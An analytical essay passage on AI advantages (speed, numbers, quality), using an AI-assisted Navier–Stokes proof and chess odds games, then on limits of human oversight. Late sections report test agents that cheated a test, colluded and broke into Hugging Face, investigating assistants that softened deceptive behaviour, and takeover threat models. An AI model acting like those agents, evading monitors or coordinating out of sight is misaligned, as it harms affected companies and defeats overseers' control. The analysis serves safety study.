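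By comparison, Buckmaster and Alpöge, two experts using AI models that were mostly available to the public, solved the forced Euler problem before OpenAI's run began, though their progress was slow for most of the year. It seems likely that a strong model and a good approach made the Navier–Stokes proof possible, and that the large number of fast agents made it quick.

### What mathematicians make of the proof

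Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society called the announcement a milestone in the history of mathematics but was concerned that outsiders cannot use the model. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) describes the result as a major advance.

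But twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal signed a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. One of them, James Maynard of Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could teach the field much.

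Hardly anyone thinks the theorem is false, because the Lean code compiles, but the written paper could still be wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the written paper and the Lean code don't match. In one place, the written paper's bound uses four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the Lean version needs five. In another, both the bound and the argument for it are different.

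They show how this can happen with a small experiment. They gave Astra a wrong proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked Astra to write this proof in Lean, it returned a correct proof instead, so the successful check didn't show that the original argument was sound.

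Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. By November, Lei and Ren had written up the argument in two long papers, which should help others check the written version too.

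The prize cannot be awarded before late 2028. Under the rules, as described in Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026), a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, wait at least two years and win general acceptance. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but in December the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims" and said that acceptance should come from understanding as well as correctness.

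By then, Buckmaster and Alpöge had made a newer claim. Their 79-page paper, published on 20 November, argues that a flow can blow up with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this result stronger than OpenAI's, and it would remove the objection about a loophole. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported five days later that the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on.

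### Results that are easier to check than to produce

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 times 97 is correct. Similarly, a Lean proof that solves the Navier–Stokes problem may take thousands of agents to find, but a computer can check it without any insight into fluids.

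Large numbers of agents are far more useful when their work is easy to check. Many independent attempts can make up for a low chance of success on each, but somebody has to pick out the one that worked. If an expert needs a day to judge each of 10,000 attempts, judging them all will take 40 working years. A computer that can judge the attempts removes most of that wait.

In OpenAI's account, the Lean check came after the search, so the agents must have had other ways to reject bad ideas while searching, perhaps by running code or criticising each other's arguments. But without Lean, other mathematicians would have had to decide whether to trust 166 pages they could barely read.

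Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is a similar case from software. AI agents rewrote 535,496 lines of code in another programming language in 11 days, using about 50 workflows (planned sequences of tasks for agents), with one engineer supervising. This is probably the 500,000-line translation that Genewein and colleagues list among the achievements of 2026. One person can't carefully read an average of nearly 49,000 lines a day, so the engineer had to rely on automatic checks for most of the code. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and tests can show whether the new program behaves like the old one.

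The port was easier in one respect, because the agents could translate a working version of Bun piece by piece, while the Navier–Stokes agents didn't know which of the four statements were true. But software tests are weaker than a check in Lean, since they cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that the statement is the intended one. This can take little work even when the proof is enormous. In October OpenAI announced a proof of part of another Millennium Prize Problem, about the equations of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, and said they were satisfied after 15 days. They did not claim to fully understand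 the 1,147-page written proof.

Most research has no tool like Lean to check results automatically. *Understanding AI* suggests that AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In medicine, 10,000 agents could propose 10,000 drugs in an afternoon, but the clinical trials would take as long as they do now.

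## Chess: the value of a skill gap, and predicting a stronger player

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run combined several advantages, but board games make it easy to test them one at a time. Every game has a result, players have recorded millions of games, and an organiser can change how many people play on each side, how long they get to think, or which pieces they start with.

### Elo ratings

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which take their name from the physicist Arpad Elo. A rating means nothing by itself, but the gap between two ratings predicts how the players will do against each other. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. If the stronger player is d rating points ahead, that player's average score per game should be:

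expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 36 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 0.1 |

Each 400-point increase in the Elo rating gap multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so the odds are 10 to 1 at a gap of 400 and 100 to 1 at a gap of 800.

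The world championship match that began in Geneva on 24 November 2026 is an example. According to Kommersant's *Без сомнений в узбеке*, the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, was rated 2782 and the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, 2710. This 72-point gap, which Kommersant calls huge, gives an expected score of only 0.60 per game, or about 4.2 points from seven games. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) reports that Sindarov led by two wins to none at the halfway mark, so he had 4.5 points.

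The Elo formula has the same shape as the one that links IQ to the chance of solving a problem. Unlike IQ, Elo can measure skill beyond the human range, because a program can earn a rating by playing other programs. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* puts the best chess programs above 3,600 and Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human, at 2,833. At that gap, Carlsen could expect two or three draws in 100 games and no wins. This estimate is rough because programs get their ratings mainly from playing each other, not people.

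### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, played a single game over the internet against everyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They voted on each of Black's moves, and the team played the move with the most votes, even without a majority. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, or about two days for each pair of moves. He wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

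Nearly all of those people would have lost to Kasparov quickly on their own, so the team was far stronger than its typical member. Voting alone doesn't explain this. Suppose a position has one good move and only one voter in 1,000 can find it. That move gets about 50 of 50,000 votes and loses. A large team benefits from its best members only if they can persuade the others.

The organisers had provided for that by hiring four young coaches, who recommended moves before each vote. One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, worked closely with the strongest analysts on the game's message board. This made the team more like a small expert staff with thousands of helpers than a crowd. Many voters also consulted chess programs, so part of the team's strength came from machines. Kasparov later admitted reading the public message board, where he could see which replies the team was preparing. The coaches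 and programs inflate the apparent value of large numbers in this game, although Kasparov's access to the board reduces it.

A single game also can't show how big the gap was. In a similar game in 2025, more than 143,000 people held Carlsen to a draw.

### Training against thinking time

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, gets its strength from two kinds of computation. During training, it plays itself millions of times and learns which moves are promising. During a game, it searches ahead from the current position. A deeper search can make up for weaker training, and vice versa.

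*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones. Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs on boards of several sizes. Ten times as much training made up for roughly a 15-fold cut in the search at each move. Jones was surprised at how easily one could replace the other, and suggested that this is because search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

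The best mix of training and search depends on how much a program will play. Training uses compute once, but search uses it at every move, so heavy training is more efficient for a program that will play a million games.

Jones also found that strength grew smoothly with computing power, and suggested a simple model to explain this. Each program in effect has a pool of strategies proportional in size to its computing power, and the program whose pool contains the best strategy wins. If one pool is twice as large as the other, it contains the best strategy two times out of three, which corresponds to a gap of about 120 Elo points. Ten times the computing power gives odds of 10 to 1, a gap of exactly 400 points.

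Hex has very simple rules, so Jones wondered whether other games would behave the same way. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found smooth growth in Connect Four and Pentago as well. It also calculated from Jones's results that the odds of winning on small Hex boards grow with computing power raised to about 1.3, so ten times the computing power would give odds of about 20 to 1.

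Language models allow the same trade. Reasoning models, which became common in 2025, write long working notes before they answer, and longer notes usually lead to better answers in mathematics and programming. The agents on the Navier–Stokes problem did this on an extreme scale. The exchange rate varies much more than in Hex, because extra thinking cannot supply a fact that the model never learned and cannot work out.

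### Playing without a rook

A stronger player can offer "odds" by starting the game without one of the usual pieces. By the traditional count, a knight is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. A master who loses a knight for nothing usually has good reason to resign. Odds games show how big a starting advantage is needed to make up for a gap in skill.

Most of the recent evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a free program modelled on AlphaZero. Versions made for odds games had played more than a million games on the website Lichess by December 2025. The table shows matches against strong players. The times in it apply only to the humans in the longer games, because Leela moved almost instantly.

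| Leela gave up | Opponent | Human's time for the game | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 | various fast games | 3–7 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | various fast games | 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 14–2 |
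| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166, November 2025 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| Queen, for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, early 2026 | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14–20 |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, but Leela lost clearly to one and beat the other nine months later. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the improvement to a new network that the developers had trained for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an earlier unofficial match in which they tried such a network against Lenderman. By the Elo formula, the change from 3 points out of 10 to 9.5 out of 14 corresponds to a gain of nearly 280 rating points, though 24 games are a small sample.

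Leela had not become 280 points better at ordinary chess. According to a commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, the developers trained the odds networks against Maia, a set of programs that imitate human players, so Leela practiced against opponents who make human mistakes. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds games, playing the best move matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means giving away a few more pawns.

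This also explains why a longer search can make Leela play worse. Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster, runs the odds programs on his home computers. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Kaufman (2025) says that a deep search rates every move as hopeless because it looks too far beyond what the human is likely to see. Leela then picks the move that would hold out longest against a strong computer, not the one most likely to confuse a person. Kaufman therefore limited the search to 20,000 positions a move at knight odds, which takes about a second, and to only 800 at queen odds. He raised the knight-odds limit to 30,000 after Benjamin did well on the first day, since a player with an hour on the clock would see more. Another forum member objected that a proper search would weigh each reply by how likely a human is to play it. Kaufman agreed but said nobody had found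 a better method for odds games. Extra thinking evidently helps less, or even does harm, when it is based on wrong assumptions about the opponent.

People also play much better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares the 31 slow games at rook odds with 59 fast ones against players from the world's top 50. Leela performed like a player rated 2321 in the slow games and 2909 in the fast ones. It played at blitz speed in both, so most of the nearly 600-point difference should come from the humans' time to think. In a 60-move game, the humans had about two hours instead of five minutes, or 24 times as long. In Jones's pool of strategies, that much extra computation would add about 550 points, which is surprisingly close to the difference in Leela's ratings.

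The comparison is imperfect because the opponents in the fast games were much stronger players. Against only the titled players in Jerusalem, Leela performed at 2417, which reduces the difference to about 490 points. With either difference, someone who could think 24 times faster than an equally skilled opponent would score around 95%. Thinking ten thousand times faster would probably not give a proportionally larger advantage, since a player who has already found the best move gains nothing by looking for longer.

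### How big a lead people need

The table gives rough estimates of the rating a human needs for an even match. The classical figures come from the Leela project. The blitz figure for a knight is based on a result in Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. Before Nakamura's match, players from the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 550 points. The blitz figure for a queen comes from *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a TalkChess forum discussion.

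| Leela gives up | Blitz (3 to 5 minutes) | Classical (90 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | over 3,200, higher than any human | 2,600 |
| Rook | 2,900 | 2,400 |
| Queen | 2,350 | no estimate |

If Leela's ordinary rating is about 3,600, a knight makes up for a gap of about 1,000 rating points in classical chess, and a rook for about 1,200. In ordinary games, a player rated 1,000 points lower would score the equivalent of about three wins in 1,000 games. These conversions are rough because Leela's ordinary rating comes from a different network playing other programs.

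The same lead is worth much less to a player with little time. According to the same forum discussion, a player must be at about Nakamura's level to play the computer evenly at queen odds in one-minute games without extra time per move. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura drew his match under those conditions. *Intermediate Superintelligence* had used chess to argue that a computer's advantage has limits, because a computer giving queen odds could not beat the human champion. That is very likely still true when the champion has an hour to think, but it is no longer obvious in one-minute games.

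Even small changes to how a game starts can matter. Kaufman reports that moving first was worth about 160 points to a human in blitz games at queen odds.

People who are ahead can lose even when they play well. Lichess gives each player an accuracy score based on how closely their moves match a strong program's. Nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with less than 97%, and some players lost with over 90%. Leela kept the position complicated and gradually narrowed the gap until one serious mistake by the human made the game close. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares the experience to playing while tired and making one blunder after another.

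The humans who did well mostly avoided complications. Sadler passes on Navara's advice to trade queens and keep the game simple. Benjamin won his first two games by building closed positions with symmetrical pawns, an old weakness of chess programs, and then settled for draws to protect his lead.

Practice against the same program helped too. In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 games after it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds before Jeffery Xiong won the prize. He lost more games than he won on his first day. He said many one-minute games against the queen-odds version had prepared him.

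### Moves, results and limits

A weaker player can know that Leela will probably win without knowing which moves it will play. In 2008 Yudkowsky used chess to explain why. A beginner who could predict exactly what Kasparov would play in any position could play those same moves and be as good as Kasparov. So anybody who plays worse than Kasparov must be unable to predict some of his moves.

The argument rules out perfect prediction but not partial prediction. Anyone who knows the rules can predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, and many other moves are just as obvious. But partial prediction is less useful than it sounds, because a spectator who guesses each move correctly 90% of the time has less than a 2% chance of getting all 40 moves right, and the moves they miss are often the ones that decide the game.

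People can also predict a program's moves exactly by running a copy of it. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, because someone with a copy of Leela can play as well as Leela. But to predict a dangerous AI this way, people would have to build and run it, and the copy would need the same information as the original to make the same choices.

Predicting the result takes much less skill. A spectator who has never learned how a knight moves can look up two ratings and apply the Elo formula. They need to know only that both players are trying to win and how they have done in the past. Jones could even calculate how strong a Hex program would be from the board size and the computing power used, without studying the program's moves.

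Outside games, people rarely have such ratings. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky writes that it is hard to tell apart the levels above one's own. A beginner who always loses to both a player rated 2,000 and one rated 3,600 can't tell from those games which is stronger, but the two can play each other to find out. If two AIs propose research plans that no expert can follow, experts may have to wait for the results to learn which AI was better, or whether either was any good.

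The most dependable predictions are about limits, because they hold for a player of any strength. A king and a knight can never checkmate a lone king. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, so if such a position is drawn, nobody can beat a player who defends correctly.

A limit of this second kind protects only people who can take advantage of it. The chess program Leela would lose to perfect play after giving up its queen, but it still beats most people from that position. Outside chess, a law of physics holds whatever people do, but a computer system that is secure only if its staff never make a mistake offers much weaker protection.

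### Predicting a fast mind or an organisation

If an AI's reasoning is ordinary but very fast, a person of similar ability could in principle predict what it will do by starting from the same information and working through the same problem. But at 10,000 times human speed, one day of the AI's thinking would take a person 27 years to retrace, so the prediction would come long after the AI had acted.

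People would still be better off than with an AI whose reasoning was beyond them, because they could check its reasoning step by step afterwards and expect to follow it. They could also prepare for short tasks, as a chess player analyses an opening for weeks before a game in which the opponent has a few minutes to respond. But equal ability doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, even with plenty of time. Two grandmasters with the same rating often choose different moves, because many positions offer several moves that are about equally good.

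Outsiders can also predict an organisation by reading its internal communications, since its members have to tell each other what they plan to do. Kasparov could read the World Team's discussion, so he didn't need to guess everything it might think of. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule out this sort of prediction, because it applies to someone who has only the position to go on. Someone who reads the plan can know the next move without being able to invent it, just as a mediocre player who saw Leela's next move on a screen would know the move but not why it was good.

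Physical projects leave traces even when their members keep quiet. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly suspected that they were secretly working on a bomb. A plant the size of Oak Ridge is also hard to hide.

An organisation of AIs can produce records faster than people can read them. The agents on the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million messages in less than four days. At ten seconds a message, one person would need nearly four working years to read them. Searching for suspicious words would be quicker but would miss plans written in ordinary language. Other AIs could read everything, but people would need reason to trust their summaries. Monitoring also depends on the messages being honest and readable. An opponent learns very little from a team's public message board if the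 team knows that he is reading it and makes its real plans elsewhere.

### Where chess is a poor model

The rules of chess don't change, and both players know them. A beginner may not foresee a combination but can confirm that every move in it was legal. In science, war or business, nobody knows every possible move. In 1937 a general who had planned for every known weapon could not have planned for an atomic bomb, because nobody had yet discovered fission. A more capable mind may therefore win through something its opponents didn't know was possible, and people can predict its limits only as well as they know the rules.

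Both chess players also see the whole board. In most real contests, some information is missing, and cleverness can't always replace it. Poker is closer to those contests. The best poker player loses many hands to amateurs because players can't see each other's cards and the deal is random. With a skill gap that would win nearly every chess game, the stronger player might win only slightly more than half of these hands, but would still come out ahead over thousands of them.

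Chess players take turns, so a fast player can use the extra time only to choose a better move. Outside chess, a fast mind could act many times before its opponent responds, as if it made 50 moves to its opponent's one. Results from timed chess may therefore underestimate the value of speed, at least in work that doesn't have to wait for anything physical.

Chess players can play again after a defeat. Xiong needed repeated games to learn how to beat Leela, and Leela's developers needed them to train the program. Without a good enough simulation, an AI can't practise a contest with all of human society millions of times, so its advantage should be smaller than Leela's. But after losing such a contest, people might not be able to try again and learn from the defeat as Xiong did.

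Finally, everyone knows what a chess player is trying to do. The prediction that Leela will win depends on its developers having trained it to win. If they had trained it to draw with as many pieces as possible on the board, its rating would be much lower, and anyone who took that for a lack of skill would underestimate it. Developers give a chess program one simple aim and can check it by counting wins, but they have no equally simple test for a general AI's aims. People might therefore correctly judge that a general AI is very capable and still be wrong about what result it will produce.

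## Which kinds of advantage make an AI hard to control

People can control things they can't predict. A fence contains a tiger even though the zookeeper doesn't know where the tiger will walk next. To notice, stop or correct what an AI does, people need enough time to react, enough attention to see what is happening, and enough understanding to tell a sound plan from a bad one. They lack enough time when the AI is fast, enough attention when there are many AIs, and enough understanding when the AI has better ideas than theirs.

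### Speed and reaction time

The table converts some ordinary human delays into subjective time for a faster mind.

| What people do | Time it takes | At 10 times human speed | At 1,000 times | At 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| React to a warning light | 0.25 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 4 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Decide whether an alarm is real | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 3 weeks | 7 months |
| Hold a meeting next week | 7 days | 10 weeks | 19 years | 190 years |

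The 30 minutes come from a rule described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). When a severe alarm goes off, OpenAI's staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within half an hour that the alarm is false. The agents on the Navier–Stokes problem wrote at roughly 12 to 30 times the pace of speech, so in half an hour each could write as much as a person says in six to 15 hours. A supervisor can probably cope with that much, but not with seven months' worth.

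The simplest remedy is to slow the AI down. Its operator can run it on fewer chips, or let it think at full speed but hold certain actions until a person approves them, as a bank might hold a large transfer for a day. Holding actions limits how much damage an AI can do in a day, but not how well it can prepare. At 10,000 times human speed, an AI that waits a day for approval has 27 subjective years to work on its next request, and a person may have only an afternoon to review it.

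Slowing an AI down also costs its builders money. Vinge expected builders who restrict their machines to lose out to builders who don't, and some work, such as defending a computer network against a fast attacker, is useless at human pace.

Automatic stops avoid some of this problem. American stock exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, without anyone having to decide first. OpenAI wants to work towards automatic shutdowns for severe problems with its AI agents. Automatic stops work if people can describe the danger in advance, a computer can measure it, and a false alarm does little harm. A 7% fall is easy to measure, but it is much harder to write a rule that detects when an AI is working on something nobody asked for without also interrupting ordinary work.

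### Numbers and reading

At ten seconds each, the 2.7 million messages from the Navier–Stokes run would take nearly four working years to read:

2,700,000 × 10 seconds = 27,000,000 seconds = 7,500 hours

Keeping up with the agents during the 88-hour run would have taken 85 people reading around the clock, or about 256 people in three shifts.

A large company could afford to have people read the messages. At $50 an hour, that would cost $375,000, or about 4% to 6% of NPR's estimate for the computing. But the messages were only a small part of the 130 billion tokens the agents wrote. Reading all of those tokens, which come to nearly 100 billion words, would take one person about 3,250 working years at 250 words a minute. It would cost about $325 million, at least 30 times as much as the computing, and most of the readers would have to be mathematicians.

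A supervisor can read a random sample instead. One person can read about 3,000 messages in a working day. If one message in 1,000 mentions something worrying, a day's sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 27 of the 2.7 million messages do, the chance falls to 3%, and the reader would need nearly five months to raise it to 95%. Sampling can therefore show what a large group of AIs usually does, but it is likely to miss something rare. The reader also has to recognise a worrying message, which can be hard without the rest of the conversation.

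Automated checks help with rare events. Suppose a program catches 99% of the worrying messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag nearly all of the 27 worrying messages and about 27,000 harmless ones. One person could read all the flagged messages in 75 hours, a hundredth of the time it takes to read everything. The check saves this much time only if the program is that accurate, and if the program is itself an AI, people need a reason to trust it.

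### Quality and judgement

An AI with a large quality advantage may be hard to supervise even if it works slowly and alone. A person can read its whole plan, understand every sentence, and still be unable to tell whether the plan would work.

People can get around this when they can check a result without following the reasoning, as OpenAI did when it verified the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean. Medicine has long relied on the same approach. Doctors prescribed aspirin from 1899 and could see that it relieved pain, but nobody explained how it worked until 1971.

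A check of this kind covers only what people thought to test. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, helped people sleep, but it also caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Nobody had properly tested its effects during pregnancy. An AI's design for a drug or a power grid could likewise pass every test and still have an effect that nobody looked for, whether the AI intended it or overlooked it.

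People also can't test some plans before adopting them. If an AI proposes a new pension system, they won't know for about 40 years whether it works. Until then they have to judge the AI's argument for it, and an AI that reasons much better than they do could probably make a bad argument look good. They could accept only plans that experts can follow step by step, but they would then lose many of the ideas that made the AI worth having.

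Each remedy also works less well when an AI has several advantages at once. An operator who pauses 10,000 agents after an hour still has 85 hours of messages to read. Reading only a sample helps little if the operator can't understand the messages. A test that takes a week can't keep up with agents that produce a new design every minute.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Most were trying to cheat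 on a cybersecurity test, often because OpenAI had unintentionally given them an unsolvable task.

The attack began on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face detected it early the following week and disclosed it on 16 July, still not knowing who was responsible. An alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, nine days after it began. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders accessed a limited set of internal data and several passwords or similar credentials, but the company found no tampering with the models and data it hosts for the public.

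The agents don't seem to have had a large quality advantage. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, but skilled human security researchers do this too. They also misunderstood how OpenAI would mark the test. Many already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores. They sometimes got in each other's way.

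The number of agents mattered more. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents together reached some goals that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The agents also divided up the work, and one sent out hundreds of assignments.

The amount of material was a problem for the investigators too. One person could read 70,000 messages in about five working weeks, at ten seconds each. But they also had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average were three million tokens, one person would need nearly 100 working years to read them all. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

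These AI assistants wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two sets of records that didn't exist. The assistants also tended to adopt the attacking agents' view of events, which made some deceptive behaviour sound harmless. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, saw no strong reason to think the assistants would sabotage the work this time but expects that to change.

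Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

It is less clear how much the agents' speed mattered. The attack unfolded over a weekend, faster than many companies could respond. But OpenAI had a program for monitoring its agents' reasoning and wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, which is plenty of time to stop a test. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has improved the program since learning how the attack happened.

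In late May, a team at OpenAI had already noticed agents leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise how significant this was. Information failed to spread within the organisation, as happened with Abelson's work in the Manhattan Project. The incident is therefore good evidence that many agents of roughly human ability can do serious damage when nobody is watching closely, but weaker evidence about how they would do against people who were monitoring them carefully.

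### How large a lead is too large

Writers who disagree about whether people can control advanced AI often disagree about how much of an advantage it would need to escape control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) divides experts into three groups. The first expects whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate everyone else. The second expects superintelligence to escape its builders' control, which would probably lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human power. The third expects AI to take over much human work without changing the world so fundamentally. The first two groups largely agree about how powerful AI will become but disagree about whether its builders can control it.

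Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose control of AI. Their *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that AI may gain a decisive advantage even if it is far better than humans in only one or two ways. They point to the Spanish conquistadors, who had much the same brains as the people they conquered but were ahead in technology and planning. They also expect small advantages to grow quickly. Amadori and colleagues describe a similar argument about AI research: an AI that is slightly better at improving AI widens its lead with every improvement.

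The conquistadors also had help. When Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521, tens of thousands of local allies fought on his side, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. Other Spaniards with similar weapons failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four reached Mexico. History therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim here, which is only that a lead in one or two areas *may* be enough. It doesn't show that such a lead usually is enough. The alliances aren't entirely reassuring either, because an AI could also find people willing to help it.

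The starting position matters as well. A chess grandmaster can hold off a much stronger program that starts without a rook. Similarly, in any contest with AI, people would start with control of the factories, the armies and the computers the AI runs on. This advantage shrinks as people hand more of that control over to AI.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough copies of them. Even if the 50 million AIs in Amodei's country were no cleverer than people and ran at the slowest speed in his range, they would do as much thinking as roughly one in seven of the world's workers.

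Large numbers don't guarantee power. Around 1900, about a thousand senior British officials, backed by an army and many Indian employees, governed nearly 300 million people in India who had little chance to act together. To gain power from their numbers, AI copies would need a common aim and a way to coordinate without people stopping them. The Hugging Face incident makes such coordination more plausible, because agents that were supposed to work alone formed a working organisation within days. But they depended on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could end their runs.

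The same would be true of a much larger group. If each copy used one kilowatt, 50 million would need 50 gigawatts, about the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. People could switch off that much equipment if they agreed to and still had physical control of it. But they might hesitate if the copies were running hospitals, banks and the power grid. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest for a world that already depends on AI.

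The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power. Being clever doesn't give anyone money, legal authority or access to machinery, and institutions can limit how much of these they give to AI. For example, a brilliant bank clerk still needs a second signature to approve a large payment. Genewein and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI may be a "normal technology", whose effects would be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and would arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

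The Hugging Face incident provides evidence for and against this view. OpenAI hadn't given the agents access to the internet, but they got it anyway. In computing, a skilled enough AI can sometimes use its intelligence to gain access it wasn't given, and access is a kind of power. But OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards for the test. It later found that the model's tendency to break into other systems during this test can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT.

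Even a 100-fold drop in the rate of serious problems may not be enough when there are many agents. If the rate fell from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, a company that ran a million agents would still have about 100 serious problems. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that institutions can do a lot to limit an AI's power, but only if they want to. Companies gain by giving their agents more access, because an agent that can send payments and change software is more useful than one that can only make suggestions.

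Newman's *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives a different reason for hope. He expects a messy period of years, if not decades, in which AI is only modestly better than people. People could use this time to practise managing such systems and to learn from "wake-up calls", incidents serious enough to make them act but not too serious to recover from. He also thinks people need to be able to manage AI safely by the start of this period.

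The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These warnings didn't prevent the attack in July. The kind of learning Newman has in mind came only after the damage, when OpenAI paused some training and began to require monitoring for all its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests.

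How much people can learn depends on how long the period lasts. Under the forum estimate that ties IQ to computing power, people would have one to four years before an AI is 100 points ahead of them. The faster progress implied by Redwood Research's estimate would cut this to about four months, less time than many companies need to change their security systems. Newman himself expects AI to go from incompetent to highly competent at some tasks in a single generation of models, so people may get very little practice with those tasks.

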